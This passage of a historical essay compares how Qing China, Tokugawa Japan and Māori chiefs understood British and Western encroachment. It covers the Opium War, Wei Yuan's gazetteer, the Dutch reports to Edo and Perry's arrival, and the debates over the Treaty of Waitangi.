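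Beijing was the only place where anyone could have put the reports together, and the news it received from Nepal was unreliable. Michaels and Xu argue that Fuk'anggan suffered heavy losses in the last battle, made a truce, and reported a victory. Qianlong had doubts and questioned several of his officers separately, but he accepted the report and counted the campaign among his ten great military achievements. Translators also seem to have made the Gorkha king's letters humbler to suit the court. Because Qianlong accepted that Nepal had submitted, he had less reason to ask which other powers were active beyond it.

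Even so, the court did work out that the Pileng and the Yingjili were probably the same people. The coincidence was easy to notice because word of the Pileng mission reached Beijing from Lhasa in July 1793, as Macartney's ships approached. By Mosca's account, then, the divided frontier delayed the court's recognition but did not prevent it. But Qianlong could not learn from this connection alone that the British governed Bengal, or that they used its taxes to pay for an army there.

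### When the court looked across its frontiers

Qianlong could connect foreign activity on one frontier with another when he thought it worth the trouble. In 1789 he was enforcing a trade embargo against Russia. Russians used Chinese rhubarb as a medicine, and he believed they could not stay healthy without it. Officials at Aksu, in the far west, then seized almost 8,000 pieces of it. In February he ordered officials across the north-west and Mongolia to stop rhubarb from moving towards Russia. Two days later he extended the ban to Canton and Macao, reasoning that the Europeans who traded there lived near Russia and could pass it on. By late March the ban covered the entire coast, and the governor of Shandong complained of having 38 harbours to watch.

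Mosca uses the embargo to show that the Qing knew they were surrounded by connected trade routes. But they took this view only in emergencies, and afterward went back to managing each frontier separately. British actions near Tibet in 1793 did not look like an emergency, since the British had offered to mediate and had not crossed the border.

The habit continued under Qianlong's successor, Jiaqing. When two Russian ships reached Canton late in 1805, local officials reported that they came from an unknown country called Luchen, and learned who they were only after Chinese merchants asked the English. The customs superintendent wrote to Beijing for orders on 19 December. The reply arrived on 12 February, days after the Russians had received permission to leave. Jiaqing wanted to know how Russians had found the sea route to Canton.

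In an earlier book, *From Frontier Policy to Foreign Policy* (2013), Mosca describes how Qing rulers and scholars took until the middle of the nineteenth century to combine these scattered reports into a single picture of the outside world. According to *Book Reviews--China* (2014), an academic review, the book argues that the government at first failed to recognise British India as a credible threat. Harrison's evidence does not contradict this, because Qianlong's orders concern the English as a sea power that wanted a foothold. He was right about their aim and even about the place, Zhoushan, which British forces occupied in 1840, during the Opium War.

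The emperor did not know the history of Calcutta, where the East India Company had begun with three villages on a tidal river. That history would have given him a much stronger reason to refuse the British an island than the one he gave George III, which was that other nations would want one too. He refused anyway, so his ignorance of India did no harm in 1793. It mattered more for judging how much defence the coast would need. Mosca thinks that the Qing generally managed foreign trade with skill until 1840, and that this success gave officials little reason to watch the wider world constantly. The governors had orders to stop the English from occupying an island, and a few stronger forts might have seemed enough for that.

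## How Beijing and Edo responded to the Opium War

The Opium War began over opium that private merchants smuggled into China, much of it produced in Bengal by the East India Company. In 1839 Lin Zexu, whom the Daoguang emperor had sent to Canton to end the trade, forced British merchants to hand over more than 20,000 chests of the drug and destroyed it. Britain sent warships, which in July 1840 silenced the guns defending the island of Zhoushan in less than ten minutes and landed troops. The war lasted until 29 August 1842, when the Qing signed a treaty at Nanjing that ceded Hong Kong to Britain and opened five ports to British merchants.

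News of the war also reached Edo, now Tokyo, the seat of the Tokugawa shoguns. The shoguns were military rulers who had governed Japan since 1603 and, since the 1630s, had kept out almost all Europeans except Dutch merchants at Nagasaki. The Chinese and Japanese governments, which restricted foreign trade in similar ways, both had to judge what China's defeat meant for them. The usual account is that Japan heeded the warning and modernised, while China ignored it for twenty years.

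The comparison is less controlled than an experiment because the two governments were in different situations. Qing officials had to answer for the defeat, which Japanese officials only read about. Edo also stood on a bay that foreign ships could enter, while Beijing is about a hundred miles from the sea.

### Invented victories at Canton

The Chinese historian Mao Haijian has shown from the imperial archives how Qing commanders hid defeats from the emperor. They had strong reasons to do so. Lawson (2018) explains in *Mao Haijian and the Beginning of the End of Dynastic China* that the court blamed defeats on cowardly or incompetent officers because it knew little about British weapons, and that the penalty for negligence could be death. One commander at Canton lost several forts and then reported that he had killed 446 of the enemy and was close to complete victory, according to the South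 China Morning Post's *False accounting sparks war words*.

The boldest liar was Yishan, a Manchu general whom the emperor had sent to Canton to crush the British. In May 1841 the British surrounded the city, and Yishan agreed to pay them six million yuan to leave. On 26 May, while his side was flying a white flag, he wrote to the emperor that his men had sunk a steamship and burned a three-masted warship. The emperor wrote "very good" on the report.

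To explain the truce, Yishan reported on 4 June that British officers had come to the city wall, thrown down their weapons, bowed, and begged the emperor to let them trade again. He described the six million yuan paid to the British as repayment of debts that Chinese merchants owed them. The emperor believed him and allowed trade to resume. On 28 July he ordered the reinforcements on the coast to withdraw, because he disliked paying for them and thought the war was over. Four weeks later the British captured the port of Xiamen.

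More honest officials fared worse. Lin Zexu had told the emperor the truth about the most important matters and was on his way to exile in the far west. Qishan, who had negotiated with the British and had also been mostly honest, was awaiting a trial that ended in a death sentence. Yishan received gifts and a commendation, and he recommended 554 others for rewards, which gave most of the officials in Canton a reason to protect his story.

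These lies help explain why the emperor fought the war so badly, but he would have been poorly informed even without them. In May 1842 he told officials on Taiwan to ask British prisoners whether a land route connected England with China's western frontier. Lin, who knew more about the British than almost anyone in the government, had written confidently just before the war that they would not attack. By August 1842 no general could have hidden the result, because the British fleet had sailed up the Yangzi to Nanjing.

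### Lin Zexu's translations and Wei Yuan's book

At Canton, Lin had an interpreter translate extracts from Hugh Murray's *Encyclopaedia of Geography*, an English reference work of 1834. On his way into exile he passed his material to his friend Wei Yuan, a scholar who was already writing about Britain. Wei used it as the basis of the *Haiguo tuzhi*, or *Illustrated Gazetteer of the Maritime Countries*. Liu (2009), in *Birth of an East Asian Information Network*, estimates that more than seventy per cent of the book is quoted directly from Jesuit and Protestant missionaries. Wei expanded the book twice, and by 1852 it had doubled in length.

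Wei wanted the Qing to control the foreigners by learning their techniques. He proposed a shipyard and an arsenal near Canton, where French and American craftsmen would teach Chinese workers. He thought the Qing should defend their rivers instead of trying to meet British ships at sea. In a history of the dynasty's wars, finished in 1842, he argued that the government could not restrain foreigners until it translated their books and understood their affairs.

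Liu dates the first edition of the gazetteer to 1842, while the Samurai Archives entry "Haiguo tuzhi" gives 1844. Either way, Chinese readers had a long description of the West and a rearmament programme within about two years of the treaty. The government did not build the kind of shipyard the gazetteer proposed until the 1860s.

### Why reform waited until 1861

Self-Strengthening, the Qing programme of making Western weapons and ships and teaching Western languages, is usually dated from 1861, nineteen years after the treaty. In *The inner Opium War*, Polachek (1992) seeks to explain the delay through domestic politics. He argues that networks of scholars and officials around Lin, whom Chinese tradition remembers as selfless patriots, pressed for futile armed resistance largely to further their own political agenda.

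In May 1841, a crowd of local people surrounded a British detachment at Sanyuanli, a village outside Canton, and officials persuaded the crowd to go home. Lin's admirers could cite the incident as evidence that China had lost the war through treachery and didn't need foreign guns, if they believed the villagers had been about to win. This view gained influence after the Xianfeng emperor succeeded Daoguang in 1850 and dismissed the two ministers most closely associated with conciliation.

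Factional politics cannot be the whole explanation, because the conciliators had been in charge for most of the 1840s and did little to arm the country either. They had some excuse, since the treaty had brought peace at a price the government could pay, and opening four more ports could be seen as an extension of the old arrangement at Canton.

The Qing dynasty then nearly fell to internal rebellions. The Taiping rebels rose in southern China in 1851 and captured Nanjing in 1853. The war lasted until 1864 and killed at least twenty million people. The Nian rebelled further north. Britain went to war with the Qing again in 1856, and France soon joined in. By the spring of 1858 their ships were near Tianjin, the port closest to Beijing. According to a memorial to the emperor that year, in *Managing the Barbarians in Time of Crisis*, the Taiping war had left no troops or supplies for fighting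 foreigners, and conciliation was the only policy available.

The court settled for conciliation only after British and French troops entered Beijing in October 1860. The emperor had fled to Rehe and left his half-brother Prince Gong to make peace. In January 1861 Prince Gong and two colleagues sent the emperor a memorial that ranked the dynasty's enemies. Cranmer-Byng translates it in *The Establishment of the Tsungli Yamen*.

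The memorial compares each enemy to an illness or injury. The Taiping and Nian rebels were a disease of the heart or stomach. Russia, which bordered China and was eating away China's land "like a silkworm", threatened the elbows and arms. Britain was an affliction of the limbs. It wanted trade, but it acted violently, and if the Qing did not limit it, they would be unable to stand on their own. The government should therefore destroy the rebels first, then deal with Russia and finally with Britain. In the meantime it should keep to the treaties and appear friendly.

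Prince Gong was trying to win over the war party at court, so he had a motive to make the British look less urgent. But he had good reason to rank the Taiping and Russia above Britain. The Taiping wanted the throne, and Russia had just used two treaties to take an enormous area north and east of Manchuria, while Britain had gained only a tiny one at Hong Kong. His warning about Britain also meets the definition of recognition, because he judged that an unchecked Britain could deprive the dynasty of its independence.

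The emperor approved the memorial a week after receiving it. His approval created the Zongli Yamen, the first Qing office with sole responsibility for relations with the Western powers. Cranmer-Byng also translates a proposal that provincial officials send the new office foreign newspapers every month. After the emperor died later in 1861, Prince Gong directed foreign and military policy for the next two decades, according to CUHK's *Yixin (Prince Gong) 1833-1898*.

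Ignorance explains little of the nineteen-year delay. The court still knew few facts about Britain, but it knew that no Qing army had stopped the British, and officials who wanted to learn more could read Wei Yuan. Politics best explains the delay before the civil war began in 1851, including the reluctance of a thrifty emperor to spend money on a danger that seemed to have passed. After that, the government was fighting to survive and had little to spare for a navy, even if the war party had wanted one. Politics therefore accounts for roughly the first eight years of the delay, and civil war for most of the next ten.

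The civil war also helped start the reforms. The provincial leaders Zeng Guofan and Li Hongzhang set up some of the first modern arsenals and bought foreign rifles to defeat the Taiping. Those who paid for the weapons treated the rebels as the most urgent threat, as Prince Gong had.

### How the news reached Edo

Since 1641, the shogunate in Edo had required the Dutch and Chinese ships that called at Nagasaki to report foreign news. The first report of the Opium War came from a Dutch ship on 27 July 1840, only weeks after the fighting at Zhoushan. According to Liu, the report said that Britain was sending troops to take revenge on China and had more ready in India and at the Cape of Good Hope. Officials immediately questioned a Chinese captain and had a fuller account drawn up.

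That year the Dutch authorities in Batavia, now Jakarta, began sending an additional yearly report. At first it covered only the Opium War, but from 1846 it also covered other countries, according to the University of Tokyo's *Tell us of the Opium War* (2013).

The Dutch hoped that alarming news would persuade the shogunate to relax its restrictions on their trade. *King Willem II's 1844 Letter to the Shogun* (Matsukata 2011) describes how the head of their trading post and the Japanese interpreters at Nagasaki regularly altered or left out information before it went to Edo. To guard against this, Edo ordered Nagasaki from 1840 to send the Dutch originals along with the translations. It could also compare the Dutch reports with what Chinese captains said. The Daoguang emperor, by contrast, learned what had happened at Canton from the generals who had lost there.

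Although the reports were officially secret, people copied them and passed them round. Masuda (1979), in *Seigaku tozen to Chugoku jijo*, traces how one Chinese collection of edicts, battle reports and letters from the war, the *Yifei fanjing lu*, was received. Scholars at Japanese domain schools studied it closely, though one annotator thought the Chinese word for "wharf" meant "market". Hardly anyone in China seems to have read it, and later Chinese bibliographers knew only its title.

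Popular accounts of the war were less reliable. Some illustrated stories from around 1850 portrayed a British captain's wife as a warrior with miraculous powers and described a Chinese victory.

### The retreat of August 1842

Some Japanese had feared a European conquest long before the war. In 1792 a Russian envoy, Adam Laxman, arrived in the north to ask for trade. The shogunate's chief minister, Matsudaira Sadanobu, offered him a permit to enter Nagasaki, mainly to keep him away from Edo. Sadanobu worried that the mouth of Edo Bay was too wide to defend, and in 1793 he inspected part of the coast himself. He lost office a month after he returned, and his successors dropped the plan to fortify the coast.

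Four years later Fujita Yukoku, a scholar from the domain of Mito, warned his lord in a memorial that the Russians were planning to seize Japan. In *How Do People Respond to an Anticipated Future Crisis?*, Mitani quotes his complaint that people laughed at anyone who wanted to discuss defence and said they need not worry about what happened after their deaths. The lord removed Fujita from his post and confined him to his house. Fujita's warning was clear and came 56 years before a foreign squadron entered Edo Bay, though the squadron was American, not Russian.

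Most officials preferred a cheaper policy. After clashes with Russia ended in a settlement, Russian ships stopped coming, and the shogunate concluded that Westerners would not cross the world just to invade Japan. In 1825 it ordered everyone on the coast to fire on foreign ships and drive them off. Macmillan's *An Edict of Expulsion, 1825* shows that the order applied to any Western ship approaching any part of the coast. This would save the shogunate the cost of keeping watch and negotiating, as long as no country responded by sending a warship.

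On 20 July 1842 Pieter Bik, the new head of the Dutch post, reported that Britain planned to send ships to force open Japan's ports once the war in China was over. On 28 August the shogunate withdrew its 1825 order to drive off foreign ships and told coastal officials to supply them with firewood and water. Matsukata notes that the shogunate's internal discussions are obscure, but Bik's news seems to have been the immediate cause.

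The Qing signed the Treaty of Nanjing the next day. Edo had therefore reduced the risk of war with Britain before it could have known the terms of China's defeat.

The shogunate meant the new order to win time for rearmament. Takashima Shuhan, a town official in Nagasaki, had been urging it to adopt Western artillery, and officials gradually became interested, according to the National Diet Library's *Opening of Japan and Japan-Netherlands Relations*. In June 1841 he demonstrated Dutch guns and drill near Edo with about a hundred men. But two conservative officials, Torii Yozo and Izawa Masayoshi, brought false charges against him to obstruct the coastal defence policy of Mizuno Tadakuni, the leading minister. Takashima spent about ten years in custody, and the shogunate released him only after the Americans arrived.

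Sakuma Shozan, a scholar and gunnery expert, wrote to his lord in 1842 with eight proposals. He wanted the government to fortify the coast, stop selling copper to the Dutch and cast it into cannon instead, and build large Western-style ships with trained crews. Such ships had been illegal for two centuries. Far Outliers (2021) describes how the shogunate lifted the ban in October 1853, eleven years after Sakuma's letter, and ordered steam warships from the Dutch.

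Money was a large part of why Edo struggled to strengthen its defences after the Opium War. The shogunate surveyed the coast but abandoned most of its plans for new fortifications after the leadership changed in 1843, according to Cortazzi's (2008) review of Mitani's *Escape from Impasse*. Abe Masahiro, who soon became chief minister, wanted to keep Japan closed and strengthen its defences. His finance officials feared that higher taxes would cause riots and preferred to relax the restrictions on foreigners. The officials responsible for guarding Edo Bay wanted to open trade and spend the profits on weapons. All three groups took the danger from the West seriously, but they could not agree to pay for weapons.

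### The Dutch king's advice

In August 1844 a Dutch warship brought the shogun a letter from King Willem II. The king wrote that industry had made Britain eager for markets and that steamships had shortened distances. He warned that Japan might suffer as China had, and advised the shogun to relax his laws against foreigners. The shogunate's ministers replied the following July. They explained that their ancestral laws allowed diplomatic relations only with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands, and trade only with China and the Netherlands. They asked the king not to write again and said they would return any further letters unopened.

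The Dutch advice was good, but the Dutch had their own interests in giving it. Matsukata finds nothing in Dutch government papers to suggest that the king's ministers wanted Japan to open. They wanted to keep their monopoly on Japan's Western trade and to learn whether the order of 1842 meant a change of policy. A British attack on Japan would have forced them to take sides. They were satisfied when Edo refused the advice. Mitani, whom Cortazzi quotes, thinks the advice was "reasonable and honest" in hindsight, though "honest" is harder to defend than "reasonable".

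Izawa, who had helped to bring down Takashima, was by then the shogunate's magistrate at Nagasaki. If a letter attributed to him is genuine, he accepted that the British and French wanted trade rather than territory, and that violence against them could end terribly. He had some reason to distrust the Dutch, who had delivered this warning, and the letter calls them "always sly" because they kept trying to make themselves useful as intermediaries.

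The king's letter may still have done some good. In the following years officials discussed restoring the order to fire on foreign ships, and Matsukata thinks the letter helped convince them that doing so could end in defeat.

### Wei Yuan's Japanese readers

Wei Yuan's gazetteer reached Nagasaki in 1851, when a censor found three sets on a Chinese ship and reported them as possibly dangerous. Within a few years Japanese publishers had produced more than twenty reprints and translations. Most readers read it after the American squadron had arrived, so it shaped the debate that followed more than it prepared Japan for the visit.

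Japanese readers both admired and criticized Wei's book. Yoshida Shoin, a young samurai who read it in prison in 1854, repeatedly called it a fine book, but he thought Wei saw the possible gains from playing the Western powers against one another and did not understand how such powers behaved. Shoin also read an account of the Taiping rising by a Chinese interpreter with the American squadron. *Chinese and Japanese Studies of Early Sino-Japanese Contacts* describes how these two works taught him to connect disorder at home with danger from abroad.

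Sakuma, Yoshida's teacher, found that Wei had reached many of his own conclusions in the same year and called him a comrade overseas. But Sakuma, who had worked with guns himself, dismissed Wei's essay on them as careless and unfounded. He also disagreed with Wei's plan to defend the rivers because he wanted to destroy an enemy at sea. Liu attributes these criticisms to Japan's longer study of Dutch books. Sakuma could tell that Wei had assembled his material quickly from many sources.

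### A year's notice of Perry

In 1852 the Dutch told the shogunate that an American envoy would arrive the next year with several warships. Their governor-general in Batavia sent a letter and a draft treaty. Edo had refused further letters, so the magistrate at Nagasaki agreed to accept this one only on the understanding that nobody had to answer it.

Edo did almost nothing to guard the coast. It had heard similar warnings before. Japan Today's *Commodore Perry's black ships deliver a letter to Japan in July 1853* reports that an earlier Dutch message about approaching British ships had come to nothing and cost the Dutch some trust. The attack that Bik had predicted in 1842 never came either. The Dutch had also played down American plans. In 1851 their governor-general left them out of the yearly report to avoid causing the Japanese "unnecessary anxiety", which deprived Edo of a year to prepare.

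Mitani gives other reasons for the inaction. Part of Edo Castle had burned down a few months earlier, and the shogunate was paying to rebuild it. A survey had shown that the defences of Edo Bay could not cope with more than one armed Western ship, so Abe had already decided to negotiate. Mitani even thinks Abe was waiting for the Americans to arrive, because his finance officials might agree to pay for coastal defence once the ships came. If so, Abe's silence in 1852 is poor evidence that he missed the threat. It is a better example of knowledge without power, although the obstacle was partly his own colleagues.

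Commodore Matthew Perry arrived on 8 July 1853 with four warships and a letter from the American president. He left after nine days and returned in February 1854. *The Black Ships Shock* reports that his second squadron had nine vessels and more than 2,000 men, and that its flagship was 2,415 tons, compared with about 200 for a large Japanese vessel. On 31 March the shogunate signed a treaty that opened two ports to American ships for supplies but did not allow trade.

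Between the two visits, Abe asked the regional lords for their opinions and promised to excuse even answers that displeased the shogun. Tokugawa Nariaki, lord of Fujita's old domain, replied within two days. His memorial, printed in *Meiji Japan Through Contemporary Sources*, gives ten reasons against peace. He thought the relaxation of 1842 was meant to pacify foreigners while Japan armed, and complained that the lords were still badly equipped nearly twelve years later. He also cited the Opium War as proof that foreigners began with trade and went on to make unreasonable demands.

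The Dutch king had used the same war to argue for trade. Another memorial of 1853, reproduced by MIT Visualizing Cultures, also accepted that foreign aggression was a danger but argued that insisting on seclusion could no longer keep the country safe. By then Japan's leaders had been reading about China's defeat for more than ten years and knew roughly what had happened, but they still disagreed about whether it was a reason to trade or to fight.

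### What Edo gained from the warning

Beijing and Edo made their first concessions within a day of each other, but neither rearmed on a large scale until foreign forces reached its capital or the bay beside it.

| | Beijing | Edo |
|---|---|---|
| First concession to Britain | Treaty of 29 August 1842 | Order of 28 August 1842 |
| Wei Yuan's book available | By 1844 | 1851 |
| Foreign forces at or near the capital | October 1860 | July 1853 |
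| Sustained adoption of Western arms begins | About 1861 | Late 1853 |

Edo's lead in rearmament was therefore about seven years, and most of it came from Perry's arrival in 1853. News of the Opium War gave Edo a better idea of when not to fight. Edo dropped its order to fire on foreign ships, resisted calls to restore it and signed a treaty with Perry. Mitani thinks Japan might have faced long wars and lost territory if its coastal batteries had fired on Perry's ships.

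Edo also drew lessons from the second war in China before Beijing did. In February 1857 the Dutch representative, Donker Curtius, told Japanese officials how a minor incident at Canton had ended with British forces burning part of the city. He warned that Edo's condescending letters and delays might provoke something similar. According to Masuda, Hotta Masayoshi, the minister for foreign affairs, circulated the report within the government and called for a change of methods. The shogunate agreed to open trade with the Netherlands and Russia that year, and with the United States, Britain and France in 1858.

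Mitani credits Japan's escape to Abe's flexibility and to sixty years of debate, which had left him a range of policies to choose from. He thinks Japanese leaders watched the outside world because they had less confidence in their political system than Chinese and Korean leaders had in theirs. That claim is hard to reconcile with his own evidence that most Japanese officials before 1840 thought seclusion could continue indefinitely. Edo was on the coast, which is a simpler explanation for their interest in foreign ships.

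Japan was also lucky in ways that had nothing to do with how well Edo read its Dutch reports. Matsukata notes that Britain paid less attention to East Asia after 1850 because of the troubles that led to the Crimean War. In Mitani's view, Perry cared more about the glory of opening Japan than about trade, so he was willing to drop his commercial demands.

Japan kept its independence, as did Siam and Ethiopia, though the treaties of 1858 limited Japan's control over tariffs and over foreigners on its soil. The Qing lost more territory and fought more wars, but they governed most of their empire until a Chinese revolution ended the dynasty in 1912. Neither country suffered displacement on the scale seen in Bengal or New England, which weakens the claim that Japan was saved because it recognized the threat early and China was ruined because it recognized it late.

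Many samurai felt humiliated that the shogunate had accepted the treaties without a fight, and in 1868 a coalition of domains overthrew it in the emperor's name. The shogunate's response to the early warnings had made it vulnerable. Before the 1790s no rule had specifically excluded Russians or Americans. Then Sadanobu, worried about Russia, announced that Japan's ports were closed in principle to new countries, and later ministers treated this as ancient law, most clearly in their reply to the Dutch king. When the shogunate opened the ports nine years after that reply, its opponents could accuse it of breaking a sacred tradition, although the policy was only about sixty years old.

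Some of those opponents had already begun to change their minds. In 1863 the domain of Choshu attacked Western ships in the Shimonoseki Strait, shortly after two of its samurai, Ito Hirobumi and Inoue Kaoru, left for Britain to study naval technology. Choshu gave up the policy of expelling foreigners before it helped bring down the shogunate. Ito and Inoue became leaders of the new government, which kept the treaties.

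## Māori chiefs and the Treaty of Waitangi

In February 1840, a British naval captain named William Hobson asked chiefs in northern New Zealand to sign a treaty with Queen Victoria. He brought one warship, four police troopers and a sergeant. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, gives the population that year as about 2,000 settlers and 80,000 Māori. Other estimates of the Māori population range from 70,000 to 100,000.

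Before any missionary settled in their country, chiefs had heard that the British might take it. The Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, writes in its *Report on stage 1 of the Te Paparahi o Te Raki inquiry* that Europeans suggested to chiefs in 1814 that the first mission was part of a plan to enslave them. Ruatara, the chief who was to host the mission, was so troubled by this that its leader, Samuel Marsden, offered to turn the ship back. Ruatara let him continue. The fear came from a European, but Ruatara seems to have shared it for a time, so his alarm is the best candidate for a first warning.

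Little happened over the next 25 years to confirm Ruatara's fear. The chief Hongi Hika met George IV in England in 1820, and other chiefs petitioned his successor in 1831 for protection, partly against the French. In 1835 northern chiefs declared their independence, with help from James Busby, Britain's official representative. They asked the king to act as a parent to their new state so that they would not lose their authority. The Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti* (2014) describes them as believing that Britain was their ally.

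Britain had recognised the chiefs' independence, so it needed their consent to govern. It also had to hurry, because the New Zealand Company, a private colonising firm, was already buying land and sending settlers.

### The two texts

Hobson, his staff and Busby drafted the treaty in English in a few days. At 4 p.m. on 4 February, Hobson gave the draft to Henry Williams, the senior Anglican missionary in the area, and asked for a Māori version by the next morning. Williams translated it with his son Edward, who was 21 and had grown up speaking the local dialect. Busby changed one word of their translation.

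| | English text | Māori text | Hugh Kawharu's translation of the Māori (1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1: what the chiefs gave | "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | *te kāwanatanga katoa* | "the complete government over their land" |
| Article 2: what they kept | "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of lands, forests and fisheries | *te tino rangatiratanga* over lands, villages and *taonga* | "the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship" over lands, villages and treasures |
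| Article 2: land sales | the Queen's "exclusive right of Preemption" | *te hokonga*, buying and selling | an agreement to sell land to the Queen |
| Article 3: what they gained | the "Rights and Privileges of British Subjects" | *ngā tikanga katoa rite tahi* | the same rights and duties as the people of England |

Missionaries had made the word *kāwanatanga* (governorship) from *kāwana*, a Māori form of "governor". Chiefs knew of the governors in Sydney, and they knew Pontius Pilate from the Māori New Testament, where he is a *kāwana*. Waiohau Te Haara, a former bishop, told the Tribunal that *kāwana* or *kāwanatanga* appears in about 160 verses of the Māori Bible, generally for someone who serves a higher ruler. The usual word for the higher ruler is *rangatira*, a chief. A chief who knew his Bible could therefore have thought he was granting the Queen an office lower than the one he was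 keeping.

Williams had stronger words than *kāwanatanga* available. When he translated the declaration of 1835, he used *kingitanga* (kingship) and *mana* (authority) for sovereign power, and *kāwanatanga* only for the functions of government. He also knew that Britain wanted sovereignty, because the Bishop of Australia had written to him in January urging him to persuade the chiefs to surrender it. Williams later explained only that he had to avoid English expressions with no Māori equivalent. Descendants of the signatories have an oral tradition that his first draft asked for *mana* and that the chiefs rejected it, but nobody has found that draft.

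Archives New Zealand counts more than 500 chiefs who eventually signed the Treaty, on nine separate sheets. Only one sheet was in English, and 39 chiefs signed it at Waikato Heads and Manukau. The rest signed the Māori text.

### The debate of 5 February

Hobson presented the treaty to the chiefs in a tent on Busby's lawn. He told them that the Queen had no power to restrain her subjects outside her own dominions, and asked them to give her that power. Williams then read the Māori text and called it an act of love by the Queen.

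The first speaker, Te Kēmara, whose people were the hosts, said he might accept a governor who was his equal. He would not have "the Governor to be up and Te Kemara down", and he thought a governor might try him and hang him. He demanded his land back from Busby and Williams, who were both present. Kawiti said soldiers would fire on his canoes at night. Tāreha came dressed in old floor-matting and held up a bundle of fern root, the food of his ancestors, to show that he needed nothing from foreigners.

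Rewa's warning was the most specific. He asked whether New Zealand was to become like Port Jackson, the harbour at Sydney, which he had visited. According to Hobson's dispatch, written that evening, Rewa told the other chiefs that if they signed, they would become slaves, break stones for the roads, and lose their land and their dignity as chiefs.

These speeches meet the definition of recognition, but they survive almost entirely in English. The anthropologist Anne Salmond told the Waitangi Tribunal that hardly anyone wrote down the chiefs' words in Māori at the time. The fullest account is by William Colenso, the mission's printer, who took notes and published an expanded version in 1890. Settlers in the tent complained that Williams was leaving out much of what the chiefs said about land and missionaries. Hobson's report of Rewa's speech is more reliable because a ship's captain and the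 French Catholic bishop, Jean Baptiste Pompallier, also reported the remark about breaking stones. Hobson suspected that Pompallier had prompted Rewa. He may have been right, but Rewa had seen convicts at work in Sydney and could have thought of the remark himself.

Tāmati Waka Nene, an influential chief from Hokianga on the west coast, is usually credited with turning the meeting in favour of the Treaty. He accused the other chiefs of recognising the danger too late. "Is not the land already gone?" he asked, in Colenso's version. If they had turned away the traders and grog-sellers years before, he said, he would have joined them in sending Hobson home. But foreigners now covered the land and the chiefs had no power over them, he argued, so they needed a governor as "a father, a judge, a peacemaker".

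Nene was exaggerating, since there were about forty Māori for every settler in the country. But his complaint was easier to believe around the Bay of Islands, where Europeans had bought a lot of land. His brother Patuone also spoke for Hobson. By one account, he held his two index fingers side by side to show that each chief would be the governor's equal.

Witnesses disagreed about what Hōne Heke, a younger chief who had learned to read at the mission, said to Hobson. Colenso recorded him begging Hobson to stay, saying that Māori were only children and the missionaries must choose for them. Others remembered him shouting at Hobson to go. Salmond suspects that Heke was being ironic and that Colenso missed it, and The Spinoff's *What did the Maori chiefs say before the signing of the Treaty* (2025) presents the speech as sarcasm.

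### Why they signed

The chiefs debated that night, and some asked the missionaries for advice. Food was running short, so the signing took place the next day instead of on the 7th. Before Heke could sign, Colenso asked Hobson whether he thought the chiefs understood the treaty. Hobson answered that it was not his fault if they did not. Between 43 and 46 chiefs signed that day, including Te Kēmara and Rewa, though Rewa was soon persuading chiefs elsewhere to refuse.

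The chiefs who favoured the treaty mostly wanted protection for their land, from the French or from Europeans already in the country. Hobson had promised to return any land that buyers held unjustly. In 1860 Nene explained that without a governor, each man would have sold his land for something like a knife, and that he had approved of a law under which only the governor could buy. Wharerahi, Rewa's elder brother, thought it good to be at peace. The governor had five policemen and can't have looked like much of a risk. NZHistory, a government history site, suggests that the huge Māori majority made many chiefs readier to sign.

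On 12 February Hobson held a second large meeting, at Māngungu in Hokianga. Makoare Taonui, who had also been to Sydney, was glad to have a governor for the settlers but said his own people wanted none. He reminded the meeting that the Queen had first sent missionaries, then Busby with a flag, and now a governor, each on a higher salary than the last. Frederick Maning, an Irish trader living among Māori, said English law should apply only to British subjects. Hobson replied that English law could operate only on English soil. This was the closest he came to explaining that he needed authority over the country as well as the settlers. But he then said he had come to control "a worthless class of British subjects", and asked the chiefs for the authority to do so.

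Taonui changed his mind. The Waitangi Tribunal counts 64 signatures at Māngungu. The Spinoff reports that the next day a canoe overtook Hobson's boat with a letter from fifty chiefs who wanted their names removed from the Treaty. Hobson refused and blamed Catholic missionaries.

### What they agreed to

The historian Ruth Ross did the most to draw attention to the Māori text, in a 1972 article. She showed that Hobson had sent his superiors several differing English versions as if each were the official one, which suggested to her "a considerable degree of carelessness, or cynicism". Claudia Orange, who wrote the standard history of the treaty, thought the chiefs around Pompallier had understood the treaty's effect better than most. These chiefs had a second foreign source with different interests, as did officials in Edo, who could check Dutch reports against Chinese ones.

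In *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014), the Waitangi Tribunal concluded that the chiefs had agreed to let the governor control British subjects and protect Māori, while keeping authority over their own people and territories. Britain had meant to acquire the power to make law for everyone but had not explained this. The finding covers only the signings in the Bay of Islands and Hokianga, and the Tribunal did not rule on how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it has today. According to the NZ Herald, the conclusion reversed the findings of earlier Tribunal reports.

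*Chiefs understood that ceding sovereignty meant British rule*, by the campaign group Hobson's Pledge, uses the speeches of 5 February to argue against the Tribunal. It argues that a man who feared the governor would hang him knew what sovereignty meant. This is a fair point about the chiefs who opposed the treaty. But Te Kēmara and others also said they would change their minds if they were made equal to the governor, and there is no record that Hobson told them they could not be. Felton Mathew, Hobson's surveyor-general, understood from the speech in English that the chiefs would cede sovereignty while "retaining full power over their own people".

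Two pieces of evidence fit the Tribunal's finding less well. Nene asked for a judge and peacemaker, who would presumably have had some authority among Māori too. Williams recalled telling chiefs that night that they would live under "one Sovereign, and one Law", though he wrote this years later, when critics were blaming him for the translation.

Ned Fletcher, a lawyer and historian, disagrees with the Tribunal mainly about what the British meant. He concluded that "sovereignty" in the English draft meant authority over British settlers only, according to the University of Auckland's *Ned Fletcher* (2023). On his reading, the two texts agree, and both protected Māori self-government. Mathew's account supports him. The first article is harder to reconcile with his view, because in it the chiefs cede their powers "absolutely and without reservation".

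The dispute affects how much of the threat the chiefs could have recognised. If the Tribunal is right, Hobson's government concealed its aim, but several chiefs guessed it. According to Fletcher, the men who planned the treaty had no such aim, and the danger came from later governments that ignored its promises. On neither account did the chiefs who signed knowingly give up their authority and later regret it.

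The argument returned to Parliament with the Treaty Principles Bill, which would have defined the treaty's principles, starting with the government's full power to govern. People who made submissions repeatedly cited the Tribunal's finding. Members voted the bill down by 112 to 11 in April 2025, without settling what the chiefs had understood the treaty to mean.

### The shadow and the substance

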